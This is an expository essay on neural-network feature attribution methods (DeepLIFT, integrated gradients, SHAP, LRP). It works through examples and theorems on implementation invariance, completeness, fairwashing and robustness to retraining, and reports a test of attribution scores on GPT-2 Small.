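An exact Shapley calculation at a ReLU treats every term in its weighted sum as a separate player. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, describe DeepLIFT's rules as shortcuts for this calculation. Rescale puts all the terms in one group, RevealCancel splits them into two, and both divide each group's exact Shapley value among its members in proportion to their terms. More groups would give a finer approximation, but the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of groups.

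An earlier paper, *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2019), compared DeepLIFT's rules with exact Shapley values on a single ReLU with four input variables, using 100 random inputs and a zero baseline. A modified version of RevealCancel came much closer to the exact values than Rescale did, and somewhat closer than the original RevealCancel.

Better rules for single units do not solve the problem of depth, though. Ancona and colleagues (2019) point out that the chain rule doesn't hold in general for Shapley values. Consider again the network y = ReLU(u + x₃ − 1), where u = x₁ − x₂, at the input (3, 1, 1) with a baseline of zero. If we treat u and x₃ as separate players, we can compute exact Shapley values at this unit. The signal u adds 1 to the output if it arrives first and 2 if it arrives second, so it gets 1.5, and x₃ gets 0.5. Since u has risen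 by 2, its multiplier is 1.5 / 2 = 0.75. Passing this back gives x₁ a score of 3 × 0.75 = 2.25 and x₂ a score of −0.75.

The Shapley values of the whole function are 2, −0.5 and 0.5. The multiplier of 0.75 is right for u as a whole but wrong for x₂, because in half of the orders x₂ is added while the ReLU is off and has no effect. RevealCancel's cruder grouping happens to give the right value for x₁ in this network.

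Ancona and colleagues also measured how far DeepLIFT is from the Shapley value on three trained networks. One predicted the severity of Parkinson's disease from 18 features, few enough to compute exact Shapley values, although each explanation took 2¹⁸ = 262,144 runs of the network. For DNA sequences and handwritten digits, they sampled random orders of the features until the estimates settled, which took about 6 million runs for 50 digits. On the DNA network, the combination of Rescale and RevealCancel that DeepLIFT's developers used for such data came closest among the methods that use a backward pass. Ancona and colleagues still call the backward-pass methods fast but coarse approximations. Their method, which propagates probability distributions through the network to represent random sets of features, came closer on all three tasks but needed more computation.

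Sampling has errors too, but unlike DeepLIFT's, they shrink as one samples more orders. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) classifies DeepLIFT as biased but free of variance. It gives the same scores every time, so identical scores from two runs don't show whether they are close to the Shapley values.

### Averaging over baselines

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced Deep SHAP, which combines DeepLIFT's backward pass with Shapley values for the network's components. This changes nothing for a ReLU, because a ReLU has only one input and DeepLIFT's Rescale rule already assigns that input the full change in output. The results can differ at units with several inputs, such as max-pooling. If three inputs go from zero to 5, 4 and 0, their maximum rises from zero to 5. An ordinary gradient gives all the credit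 to the first input, while the Shapley values are 3, 2 and 0.

The original Deep SHAP used the average input as its only baseline. Lundberg and Lee acknowledged that this assumes independent features and a linear model. With a nonlinear model, the output at the average baseline can differ from the average output. For example, a single ReLU with baselines of −1 and 1 outputs 0 at the average baseline of 0, but its average output is ½.

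Chen and colleagues corrected this in 2019 by computing scores against many baselines separately and averaging the scores. Completeness then takes the form

A₁ + … + Aₙ = F(x) − (average of F over the baselines)

This also removes a limitation that DeepLIFT shares with integrated gradients. With a black baseline, a black pixel matches the baseline, so its score is always zero. Chen and colleagues (2021) explained an image classifier using a black baseline and then using 1,000 random training images as baselines. Dark pixels received very little credit with the black baseline and a large share with the training images.

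The scores also depend on which baselines go into the average. Age and sex dominated the explanation of a 74-year-old man's predicted mortality when the baselines came from the general population. When the baselines were other older men, his sex no longer counted, age mattered less, and physical activity mattered much more.

Chen and colleagues prove that averaging exact single-baseline Shapley values gives the exact Shapley values for a model whose missing features come from a randomly chosen baseline. Deep SHAP averages Rescale scores instead, which the theorem doesn't cover. Averaging removes Rescale's errors only if they cancel. Neither feature affects the output of the idle network f − g, but at (3, 1) Rescale gives them scores of −0.5 and 0.5 with the baseline (0, 0), and −0.33 and 0.33 with the baseline (0.5, 0). The averages are about −0.42 and 0.42.

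Deep SHAP does guarantee that the scores add up correctly at every stage, provided the rule for each stage is complete. Chen and colleagues use this to explain chains of models with different owners. For example, a bank might base its lending decision partly on a fraud score and a credit score from other companies. Each company can divide the attribution for its score among its inputs without revealing its model, whereas a method that needs to run the whole chain would require access to every model.

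They acknowledge that Deep SHAP need not satisfy implementation invariance or the other axioms. They recommend it for debugging and for finding leads to study more closely. For high-stakes decisions, they suggest using a method that satisfies the axioms and running it to completion, or using a model that people can interpret directly. In the lending example, neither may be possible, because no single company has access to the whole chain.

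## Must an attribution ignore how the network is built?

DeepLIFT often agrees with integrated gradients on trained networks, but the cases where they disagree still need interpretation. The Rescale rule gives the networks f and g different scores even though they compute the same function. This is an error only if an attribution should describe the function alone.

### The case for ignoring the wiring

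Sundararajan and colleagues give two arguments for implementation invariance. One is that the definition of attribution doesn't mention hidden units. The other is that if two training runs produce the same function, their random starting points shouldn't change the explanation.

Ancona and colleagues also hold that an explanation should depend only on the input and the function. *Explaining Explanations* (2020), which extends integrated gradients to interactions between features, warns that scores may otherwise reflect unimportant details of a model's structure. Its example is a method that finds interactions from a network's first layer, even though two networks can compute the same function with very different first layers.

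The axiom is most attractive to someone affected by a decision. If two lenders would make the same decision on every possible application, a rejected applicant has no obvious reason to accept different explanations from them.

The argument from training is weaker than it looks, though, because DeepLIFT gives the same scores under two familiar changes that produce an equivalent network. One is reordering the hidden units, which leaves every sum unchanged. The other is doubling the weights going into a ReLU and halving the weights coming out. Doubling the incoming weights doubles the changes in both the unit's input and its output, so the multiplier stays the same, and the halved outgoing weights cancel the doubling. The scores would differ only if training produced a stranger pair, like f and g, and two runs seem unlikely to land on exactly such a pair.

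The argument from the definition has a gap too. Suppose a lamp can run on mains power or a generator, and lights up if at least one is available. In one house the generator starts only if the mains fails, while in another both always share the load. The lamp depends on the two supplies in the same way in both houses. But when both are available, the mains alone powers the lamp in the first house, while both supplies power it in the second. People often assign credit according to how an outcome came about, so the definition alone doesn't settle whether attribution should take wiring into account.

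### Function and computation

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) uses the neuroscientist David Marr's 1982 distinction between analysing what a system computes (the computational level), the procedure it follows (the algorithmic level), and the machinery that carries out the procedure (the implementation level). Implementation invariance confines attribution to the computational level.

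A record of every calculation a network performs on an input isn't much use either. Every network has such a record, which the same paper calls a straightforward explanation. It amounts to a formal proof that this input produces this output, but it is neither concise nor illuminating. People who ask how a network works usually want something between this full record and an account that ignores how the network is built.

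DeepLIFT's scores vary with the procedure, but they don't describe it well, because one number per feature can convey very little about an algorithm. In g, x₁ passes through its own threshold and delivers only 2 to the last unit, so its score of 2 does reflect part of the computation, but a reader can't recover the threshold from the scores (2, −1) alone. The scores of −0.5 and 0.5 for the idle network f − g are harder to defend. A useful account of that network's computation would mention that two equal signals cancel, and the scores don't show this.

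In 2018, DeepLIFT's developers defended the method's dependence on how a network is built as a tradeoff for avoiding a numerical integral. That is a much more modest claim than saying an explanation should reflect how the network is built.

### Rewrites that nobody should notice

A compromise would require equal scores only when two networks differ in ways that no one regards as part of the algorithm. The standard example is batch normalisation, a layer that rescales and shifts each unit's values to stabilise training. After training, the scale and shift are constants, so an engineer can fold them into the weights of a neighbouring layer without changing any output.

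Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*, call this canonization. They note that rule-based methods such as DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) pass messages through the network, and so depend on its structure by design. They cite Grégoire Montavon's demonstration that relevance scores can differ enormously between two implementations of the same function. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) notes that one common LRP rule also depends on the implementation, and that users can handle normalisation layers in more than one way.

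To test the effect of folding, Pahde and colleagues applied two versions of LRP and a related method, Excitation Backprop, to four image classifiers before and after. They measured faithfulness by blurring regions of the image in order of their scores and recording how far the output fell. On ResNet-18, folding left the results unchanged to two decimal places. On DenseNet-121, Excitation Backprop's result rose from 0.15 to 0.31, and on EfficientNet-B0, one LRP version's result fell from 0.29 to 0.20. Folding caused these changes without changing the function each network computes, so integrated gradients gives the same scores before and after.

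Pahde and colleagues did not measure DeepLIFT, but its Rescale rule implies that folding would not change the attributions. The multipliers of two successive weighted sums combine as the weights do when an engineer merges the layers. Along a chain of functions of one number, the intermediate differences cancel.

RevealCancel is less robust. On the network x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), at (1, 3) with a zero baseline, it gives each feature ½ by keeping the +1 from x₁ and the −3 from x₂ separate. Adding a normalisation layer with a scale of 1 and a shift of 0 before the ReLU leaves the network's output unchanged but can change these scores. The change reaching this layer is −2, and DeepLIFT's published Linear rule assigns all of it to the negative part. The ReLU then receives no positive part, and the scores become (1, 0), the same as Rescale's. Software can avoid this by first folding the layer into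 the preceding linear layer, or by carrying the two parts through it separately, but the user has to know whether it does.

Rescale therefore passes the easy test and fails only on deeper rewrites, such as moving a threshold from one side of a ReLU to the other. Pahde and colleagues' recipes would not turn f into g. Nobody seems to have measured how much Rescale's scores change between trained networks that differ in this way, so we don't know how large the problem is in practice.

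### Does structure filter out noise?

Supporters of LRP have a more positive reason to use the network's structure. In deep networks, the gradient can change so quickly from one input to the next that it resembles white noise, a problem Sarpong and Commey call gradient shattering. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) argues that LRP avoids this problem by relying on that structure instead of gradients.

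*Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) shows that the backward pass of LRP-γ, a rule that gives extra weight to positive contributions at each unit, works like a smoothed version of the chain rule for gradients. Because the smoothing happens within a single pass, it takes little compute. On the image classifier VGG-16, LRP produced about 204 explanations per second, compared with 5.8 for a smoothed form of integrated gradients that evaluated the network 25 times.

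There is some mathematics behind this. Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, compare how large gradients and LRP scores can get. The usual bound on a gradient is a product of the sizes of the layers' weights, so it grows with them. For LRP-β, a rule that multiplies the positive shares at each unit by 1 + β and the negative shares by −β, they prove a bound that doesn't depend on the weights at all. If β is 0, every score is a fraction of the output between 0 and 1. For larger β and a network of n layers, the range of possible scores is at most

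2ⁿ⁻¹ · (1 + 2β) · (1 + β)ⁿ⁻¹

With β = 1 and 16 layers, this comes to about 3.2 billion, so the guarantee is of little use unless β is close to 0.

This does little to support Rescale. With a zero baseline and no biases in the network, Rescale and integrated gradients both equal gradient times input and are just as noisy, which is why *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* started its integration from several random points near zero.

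Smoothing doesn't require knowing how the network is built either. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the input. It depends only on the function, so it satisfies implementation invariance, although it needs many backward passes instead of one. Sarpong and Commey describe it as explaining a smoothed version of the model, so its scores don't quite describe the original.

The apparent noise may also reflect how the network behaves. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) asks whether the rapid variation is noise, and traces it to the architecture, particularly in ReLU networks. If the output does change that erratically with the input, a smooth heatmap is easier to read but less faithful.

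*When Explanations Lie* (2019) suggests that LRP's smoothness has this drawback. It ran sanity checks on eight methods that modify the backward pass, testing whether their heatmaps depend on the model, and only DeepLIFT passed. According to Binder and colleagues, the property that keeps LRP's scores in bounds also makes LRP respond weakly to randomised weights. DeepLIFT's success counts in its favour, but it also means that its defenders can't use LRP's best argument for using structure.

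### Retrained networks

Many users want explanations that stay the same when someone retrains the model, which is a stronger requirement than implementation invariance. The axiom doesn't help here because two training runs almost always produce different functions.

Suppose two features are equal in all the data. The models 2x₁ and 2x₂ then make identical predictions on every real example. At (1, 1), with a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives (2, 0) for the first model and (0, 2) for the second. This violates no axiom, because the models compute different functions, but a user who retrained the model and saw the scores swap would be unlikely to consider them stable.

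Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that this is unavoidable for rankings of features by their overall importance in a model. They want a ranking to be faithful, meaning that it follows each model's own scores; stable, meaning that it is the same for every equally good model; and complete, meaning that it places one feature of every pair above the other. Completeness in this sense is separate from the requirement that scores add up to the change in output. When features are strongly correlated, some equally good models score a pair of them in opposite orders. A complete ranking has to choose one order, and if it is also stable, it keeps that order for both models and so contradicts the scores of one of them.

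The theorem takes the scores as given, so it doesn't establish whether DeepLIFT or integrated gradients computes better ones. Unstable rankings are common, though. Caraker and colleagues found them in 68 percent of the 77 public datasets they surveyed. They suggest training at least 25 models and averaging the scores, which brought the rate of reversals below 1 percent but means reporting interchangeable features as tied.

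Whether to average over equally good models depends on the question. A scientist who wants to learn about the data should not care which of those models training happened to produce. But a rejected loan applicant wants to know about the model that rejected her. If another model would have relied on different features, its explanation should be different.

### Inputs that never occur

Implementation invariance is a much narrower condition than it first appears, because it applies only to networks that produce the same output for every possible input, including inputs they will never receive.

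Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, show how a bank could exploit this. Its model computes 0.9 · gender + 0.1 · income and passes the result through a sigmoid, so it discriminates heavily by gender. The bank then adds a third feature, taxes, which always equals 0.4 times income, and adds this term to the sum:

1000 · (0.4 · income − taxes)

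The term is zero for every real applicant, so no decision changes. But the weights are now 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for taxes, so gender looks negligible beside the other two.

Switching to a method that satisfies the axioms would not help, because the sum is linear and the main methods agree on linear models. For an applicant whose income is 1 above the baseline, integrated gradients, Rescale and the Shapley value all assign 400.1 to income and −400 to taxes. Gender's score does not change, so an auditor who checks only that score would still catch the bank. If the data also contained a column that always matched gender, such as a title, the bank could also move gender's weight to that column.

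The general result relies on real data usually varying in far fewer directions than there are features. If data with D features vary in only d directions, training fixes the model's behaviour only in those d directions. Anders and colleagues prove that for nearly any target explanation, there is a model that agrees with the original on all the data and has roughly that explanation. With scores scaled to lie between −0.5 and 0.5, the mean squared error between the model's explanation and the target is at most d/D. The theorem covers the gradient, gradient times input and one version of LRP, but not integrated gradients.

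Integrated gradients has a similar weakness, though, because its path can pass through inputs that never occur. Here are two networks for the lamp, where x₁ is the mains, x₂ is the generator, and each is either off (0) or on (1):

A(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + ReLU(x₂ − 2x₁)

B(x₁, x₂) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂)

Both networks output 0 when both supplies are off and 1 otherwise, so they agree on all four inputs that can occur. For the input (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients gives (1, 0) for A and (½, ½) for B. Rescale gives the same scores because each network has only one layer of ReLUs. The scores differ between the networks because A outputs 0.5 and B outputs 1 when both supplies are half on, a state that never occurs. The Shapley value uses only the four real inputs and gives (½, ½) for both networks. In the bank example, however, it also depends on unrealistic inputs, because it needs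 the model's output for people who have an income but pay no tax on it.

Anders and colleagues propose keeping only the part of an explanation that lies along the directions in which the data vary. This makes manipulation considerably harder, but it requires estimating those directions, and the scores then depend on the data as well as the model.

### When the path runs along a kink

Even on networks that agree everywhere, computed integrated gradients can depend on the wiring. Consider min(x₁, x₂) once more, now at (1, 1) with a baseline of zero, and two networks that compute it:

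x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

x₂ − ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

The two features are equal all along the straight line, so the input to the ReLU is always 0, where its slope is undefined. Software still has to assign a slope there, and if it assigns 0, the ReLU contributes nothing to the gradient. The scores are then (1, 0) for the first network, (0, 1) for the second, and (½, ½) for a network that averages the two. All three pairs add up to the correct total of 1, so a completeness check would not reveal the problem, and taking more steps along the line would not fix it.

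Strictly speaking, the axiom still holds, because integrated gradients is undefined when its whole path runs along a kink. But software can return an answer even then, so this doesn't help the person using it. Rescale has the same problem, since it uses the gradient when a unit's input doesn't change.

With ordinary trained weights, an exact tie along the whole path should be rare. It seems more plausible in max-pooling over a patch of uniform colour, where the values being compared can stay equal along the whole path from a black baseline. Where there are no such ties, two networks that compute the same function have the same gradients, so even a rough approximation with a few steps gives them the same scores.

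### Who needs the axiom?

An outside auditor needs an attribution method that ignores how the network is built, because the company under audit controls the design. With DeepLIFT, the company could add idle subnetworks until a protected characteristic scored zero, and no test of the model's outputs would reveal it. With integrated gradients, it would have to change the function, at least on unusual inputs, and an auditor who can run the model on such inputs might notice. Implementation invariance therefore prevents the easiest form of cheating, though it doesn't prevent the bank's trick.

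Engineers who compress a model or convert it to another format also need attribution scores that don't change just because the network was rewritten. A method that is unaffected by the particular rewrite they perform is enough, even if it doesn't fully satisfy implementation invariance. DeepLIFT's Rescale rule meets this requirement when the rewrite folds in normalisation layers.

The axiom is much less useful to someone debugging a single network, because the wiring stays the same. They need to know how far DeepLIFT's scores are from the right ones on that network, and they can't learn that from the axiom. A biologist looking for patterns in DNA needs conclusions that hold for any good model of the data, so she should train several networks and compare their scores, whichever attribution method she uses.

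## Does completeness let a user predict what the model will do?

DeepLIFT's defenders can point to completeness, the main axiom the method keeps. The chief benefit of completeness is that the scores come in the units of the output. Suppose an insurer's model sets a driver's premium at $1,200 a year, $300 above the premium for the baseline driver. An attribution gives $250 to her accident record, $100 to her postcode and −$50 to her age. She can check that the scores add up to $300 and see which factor accounts for most of it.

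She will probably ask next whether she would save $100 by moving to the baseline driver's postcode, or whether her premium will fall as she gets older. Completeness doesn't answer either question. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022) proves that scores satisfying completeness and linearity can be no better than random guessing for questions like these.

### One score, any slope

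The problem already appears with a single feature x, a baseline of 0 and an input of 1. Let the output rise from 0 to 1.5 as x goes from 0 to 0.5, and then fall to 1 as x goes from 0.5 to 1. A small network computes this function:

p(x) = 3·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 0.5)

Every complete method gives x a score of +1, because the output has risen by 1 and x is the only feature. But at x = 1 the slope is −1, so raising x lowers the output, even though most people would take a score of +1 to mean that raising x increases it.

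DeepLIFT gives x the same score. Between baseline and input, the first ReLU's output rises by 1 and the second's by 0.5, so the score is 3 × 1 − 4 × 0.5 = 1. RevealCancel gives the same result as Rescale here because the change in x has no negative part.

The slope of −1 was an arbitrary choice. For any number m, the function

(2 − m)·x + (2m − 2)·ReLU(x − 0.5)

is 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, with slope m at the input. With m = 0 the output is flat there, and with m = 1,000 it is extremely steep, but the score is always +1. A score of zero is no more informative. The function 2x − 4·ReLU(x − 0.5) rises to 1 and returns to 0, so x scores 0 although the slope at the input is −2. The dummy axiom guarantees that an irrelevant feature scores zero, but a feature that scores zero may still be relevant.

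Each of these scores correctly accounts for the change in the model's output from the baseline. In a model with one feature, though, a complete score contains very little information. The user already knows the model's output for the input, so the score adds only the output for the baseline.

### Why no clever reading of the scores helps

Bilodeau and colleagues show that even with many features, a user cannot recover the slope from the whole pattern of scores. They treat the user's question as a statistical test. The user wants to know, for example, whether raising x₁ slightly would raise or lower the output. She sees the scores and applies any rule she likes, including a randomized one.

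Two numbers describe how good her rule is. Its sensitivity is the probability that it answers "lowers" when that is true, and its specificity is the probability that it answers "raises" when that is true. Both are worst cases, taken over all the models she considers possible. Someone who ignores the scores and answers "lowers" with probability q has a sensitivity of q and a specificity of 1 − q, which add up to 1. The theorem states that no rule using complete and linear scores can guarantee a higher total:

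sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

For models that are sums of separate functions, one for each feature, linearity requires each feature to get the score that its own function would get alone. Completeness may use a single baseline or an average over many, so the result covers both SHAP and integrated gradients.

The argument also assumes that the possible models include some that behave one way near the input and compensate for it elsewhere, which neural networks can easily do. The baseline must also lie at least partly outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. Otherwise, the model's output at the baseline would limit how it can behave in that neighbourhood.

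The proof extends the one-feature example. Choose any list of scores s₁, …, sₙ, and give each feature its own function that is 0 at the baseline and sᵢ at the input. By completeness and linearity, the sum of these functions receives the chosen scores. These conditions don't fix the slope of each function at the input, so we can build two models with identical scores, one whose output falls as x₁ rises and one whose output rises. The user's rule is given the same numbers in both cases, so it returns "lowers" with the same probability q. It is right with probability q on the first model and 1 − q on the second, so its guaranteed probabilities of being right in the two cases can't add up to more than 1.

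The same construction works for other questions. A developer might want to know whether a network responds to a spurious feature, such as a hospital's watermark on an X-ray, but the watermark can receive the same score whether the function is flat or steep. The theorem also covers recourse, the problem of finding a change that would turn a rejection into an acceptance.

DeepLIFT doesn't satisfy linearity in general, so the theorem as stated doesn't cover it. But every model in the proof can be built with a separate branch for each feature, and on such networks DeepLIFT also gives each feature i the attribution sᵢ. The theorem's conclusion therefore applies to DeepLIFT even though it doesn't satisfy the other axioms.

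Plain gradients do let a user predict the model's behavior, at least for very small changes. The sign of the gradient shows, by definition, whether a tiny increase in x₁ raises or lowers the output, so a rule that uses this sign is always right and scores 2 out of 2. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that gradients can succeed at tasks where complete and linear methods fail.

### Tests on trained networks

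Bilodeau and colleagues also compared methods on networks trained on real data, because a worst-case theorem does not establish how trained networks behave. They used ROC curves, which plot how often a test detects a behaviour against how often it gives a false alarm. Guessing produces a diagonal line, and a good test's curve stays well above it.

SHAP and integrated gradients often did little better than guessing, while plain gradients did better on some tasks involving small changes. These results are evidence that the theorem applies to more than strange functions.

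Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model to find out. The driver could enter her own details with five different postcodes and compare the premiums. That usually takes less computation than integrated gradients, and it answers her question. The number of runs grows quickly when several features change together, since trying every combination of ten values for each of three features takes 1,000 runs. For a single feature, however, there seems to be little reason to infer the effect of a change from an attribution instead of making the change and running the model.

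### Is this a fair standard?

One objection is that the theorem's requirement is too strong. The rule must work for every model in a very large class, but users often know more about their model than that it belongs to this class. If the insurer states that its premiums never fall as accidents increase, the driver can rule out most of the functions in the proof without looking at any scores.

*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2025) makes this dependence on background knowledge precise. It starts with all the models that the user considers possible and that make the observed prediction, then keeps only those that would also produce the observed explanation. The explanation is informative if the smaller set is less flexible, as measured by how well its members can fit random labels. SHAP is uninformative when the model could be any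 decision tree but becomes informative when the user knows the tree is shallow.

Gradients run into the same difficulty. Günther and colleagues prove that a gradient is uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function with outputs between −1 and 1. Consider

x + 0.001·sin(10,000x)

This is almost a straight line with slope 1, and raising x by more than 0.002 always raises the output. But the ripple makes the gradient swing between −9 and 11, so its sign is often wrong for changes of that size. Gradients become informative when the model's slopes and curvature are known to be small. Bilodeau and colleagues' result in favour of gradients therefore applies to tiny changes, not to larger ones such as a driver moving house or having an accident.

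The other reply is that completeness isn't meant to predict what the model will do. Ancona and colleagues treat measuring a feature's effect relative to a baseline and measuring the effect of a small change as different tasks, which give the same answer only when the model is linear. Shrikumar and colleagues consider it a limitation of gradients that they describe the output's behaviour only locally, not over a range of inputs. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) tested gradients on a regression problem in which three features had linear effects. Gradients gave those features scores close to 1 whatever the features' values, which is the right slope but doesn't measure how much each feature contributed to a particular prediction.

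This reply seems right to me as far as it goes.

This argument supports using the scores to explain how the output came to differ from the baseline, but not to predict what the model will do next.

People still use explanations to predict what a model will do. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, give the example of a doctor who wants to know how a change in a patient's blood pressure would change a predicted outcome. They propose that whoever provides an explanation should also provide a card stating what a reader may conclude from it. In their loan example, the card tells a rejected applicant to raise her savings to 100 Deutschmarks (the data predate the euro). It also states that this advice holds only while she has no checking account, and that a change of job could alter the decision.

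For SHAP, they propose showing several explanations together so that readers can see how stable the scores are. This would help with the function p, whose score is 1.2 at x = 0.8, 1.1 at x = 0.9 and 1 at x = 1. Anyone who saw all three scores would notice that the output falls as x rises. However, with one feature and a baseline output of zero, those scores are just the model's outputs, so showing them on the card would amount to what Bilodeau and colleagues recommend.

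### How far can complete scores stray from the gradient?

If a model is nearly linear, accounting and prediction nearly coincide. Taimeskhanov and Garreau try to measure how nearly. They consider smooth models with d features between 0 and 1, and methods that satisfy completeness, linearity and dummy. They split the model into a linear part, which matches its value and slope at some chosen point, and a remainder. Linearity allows the method to score the two parts separately. On the linear part, the axioms leave no choice, and each feature gets its slope times its change from the baseline. Only the score of the remainder can differ between methods, and its size is at most

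L · d · M / 2

M is the model's greatest curvature, and L limits how sensitive the method is. If two models' outputs never differ by more than some amount, the method's scores for them differ by at most L times that amount.

For a linear model, M is zero and every such method reduces to gradient times input, with the baseline subtracted from the input. Taimeskhanov and Garreau conclude that faults of gradient times input, such as its tendency to act like an edge detector, may carry over to every method that satisfies these axioms.

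That conclusion is too strong for ReLU networks. Taimeskhanov and Garreau extend the theorem to them by smoothing out the kinks, but as the smoothed network gets closer to the original, its bends get sharper and M grows. The bound then grows without limit, as it must, because complete scores can be far from the gradient. For p at x = 1, for example, gradient times input gives −1, while every complete method gives +1.

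The condition on L also excludes integrated gradients. For example, the function 0.001·sin(10,000(x₁ − x₂)) has an output that stays between −0.001 and 0.001. On the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the two features are always equal, so the output stays at 0. But the slope along the line is 10 in x₁ and −10 in x₂, so integrated gradients gives the features scores of 10 and −10. Even with a smaller amplitude, a high enough frequency makes these scores arbitrarily large. The scores still add up to zero, the change in output, so they satisfy completeness. The Shapley value evaluates the function only at the four corners and gives neither feature a score above 0.001 in magnitude.

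A similar bound holds for integrated gradients. The gradient changes by at most M times the distance travelled along the line, which is at most √d long, so each score differs from the gradient times the change in input by at most M√d/2. DeepLIFT has no such bound because of idle subnetworks.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau regard completeness and dummy as too restrictive, partly because together they fully determine the scores of any model that uses one feature. They keep linearity and build attributions from functions that equal 1 inside a box and 0 outside it. One version gives each feature the model's average output when that feature stays at its actual value and the others vary over their whole range. These scores have a clear meaning, but they can give credit to a feature the model ignores. For a model that returns x₁ and ignores x₂, the scores at (1, 1) are 1 and ½. For a model with one feature,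 the score is the output itself, which gives no more information about the slope than a complete score does.

### A conflict between two kinds of importance

Dropping completeness might be worthwhile if it made local explanations consistent. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2019) shows that a single list of feature scores can't provide both completeness and this consistency. A ReLU network divides its inputs into regions and acts as a linear function within each. The paper's weak dependence condition requires the scores to stay the same throughout a region, since the model responds to changes in the same way everywhere in it.

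Ordinary completeness clearly conflicts with this. As the input moves through a region, the output usually changes, so the sum of the scores must change too. Srinivas and Fleuret prove a conflict even for a looser form of completeness, which requires only that someone who knows the input and the scores can work out the output by some fixed formula. A linear function of D features has D slopes and a constant, or D + 1 numbers in all, and a list of D scores has no room for the last one. (This sets aside tricks such as interleaving the digits of two numbers to store them as one.)

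They illustrate the conflict with a function that jumps abruptly between regions, which a ReLU network can't compute, but a continuous function shows the same thing:

x₁ + 2x₂ + 3·ReLU(x₁ − 1)

Whenever x₁ is above 1, the output rises four units for each unit of x₁ and two for each unit of x₂. With a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients gives these scores:

| Input | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Slopes at the input |
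|---|---|---|---|
| (1.2, 1.2) | 1.8 | 2.4 | 4 and 2 |
| (3, 3) | 9 | 6 | 4 and 2 |

Rescale gives the same scores because there is only one layer of ReLUs. Someone choosing which feature to raise should choose x₁ in both cases, but the scores rank x₂ first at (1.2, 1.2) because x₁ mattered less over most of the distance from the baseline.

Srinivas and Fleuret's solution is to score the network's biases as well as its features. In a ReLU network, the output equals the sum of each input times its gradient and each bias times its gradient. These scores are therefore complete without a baseline, and the gradient and bias terms stay the same within a region. For the saturated network 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, the constant 1 at the front gets the whole output of 1, and x gets nothing. This accurately describes how the network computes its output at that point, but it doesn't show a user that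 increasing x raised the output from 0 to 1.

### When the total has a ceiling

Completeness can also make scores hard to compare between inputs. In Shrikumar and colleagues' sigmoid example, the score of x₁ halved although its value doubled. This happened because the output is capped. From a baseline of 0.5, a probability can rise by at most 0.5, and completeness requires the scores to sum to that rise. One strong piece of evidence can score almost 0.5 alone, while ten equally strong pieces score about 0.05 each. A feature may therefore have a small score because its evidence is weak or because many other features also provide strong evidence.

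Shrikumar and colleagues avoid this by explaining the input to the sigmoid. For classifiers with several labels, they also subtract a feature's average contribution across the labels from its contribution to each one. A feature that raises every label's score by 3 then gets a contribution of zero, which is correct because it leaves every probability unchanged.

### Changing features inside a language model

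The more recent *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) compared attributions with the effects of interventions in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. The experiment used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that translates the model's internal activity into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable concept.

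They trained two small classifiers, called probes, to tell from these features whether a film review was positive. One probe was linear and the other had one hidden layer of 32 ReLUs. They attributed each probe's output to the features, then raised the activity of 116 features one at a time inside the language model. For each change, they measured the shift in the model's relative probabilities of "wonderful" and "awful" as the next word.

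The table gives the rank correlation between the scores and the measured effects. Importance compares only their sizes, while direction also takes their signs into account.

| Probe | Scores | Importance | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input (identical) | 0.26 | −0.05 |
| Linear | The probe's own weights | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Hidden layer | SHAP | 0.28 | −0.16 |
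| Hidden layer | Integrated gradients | 0.28 | −0.05 |
| Hidden layer | Gradient times input | 0.20 | −0.03 |

Xie and Al-Moubayed describe the agreement on importance as moderate for the linear probe. No attribution method did significantly better than chance on direction. The SHAP scores for the hidden-layer probe came from software that implements Deep SHAP, which averages DeepLIFT scores over many baselines, so testing those scores is close to testing DeepLIFT.

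The poor result on direction is weaker evidence against completeness than it looks. For the linear probe, a feature's score, averaged over 2,000 sentences, is its weight times the difference between its mean activity in those sentences and in 100 background sentences. Both sets are random samples from the same collection of reviews, so the difference is mostly sampling noise, which can easily flip the score's sign. That would explain why the probe's weights alone predicted direction much better. Completeness also applies only to the model being explained, which here is the probe, while the interventions measure the language model.

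Scores for individual sentences avoid the averaging. Xie and Al-Moubayed tested SHAP on 100 sentences by switching off features that were active in them. The correlation with direction was 0.14 for the linear probe and 0.09 for the other, stronger than for the averaged scores but still weak. They also edited sentences so that they knew where the sentiment had changed. When they added a clause that expressed a feeling, the scores distinguished the affected features from others fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.79, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they deleted the only emotional word, the AUROC was 0.52. They suggest that a deletion changes many features, each by too little to detect.

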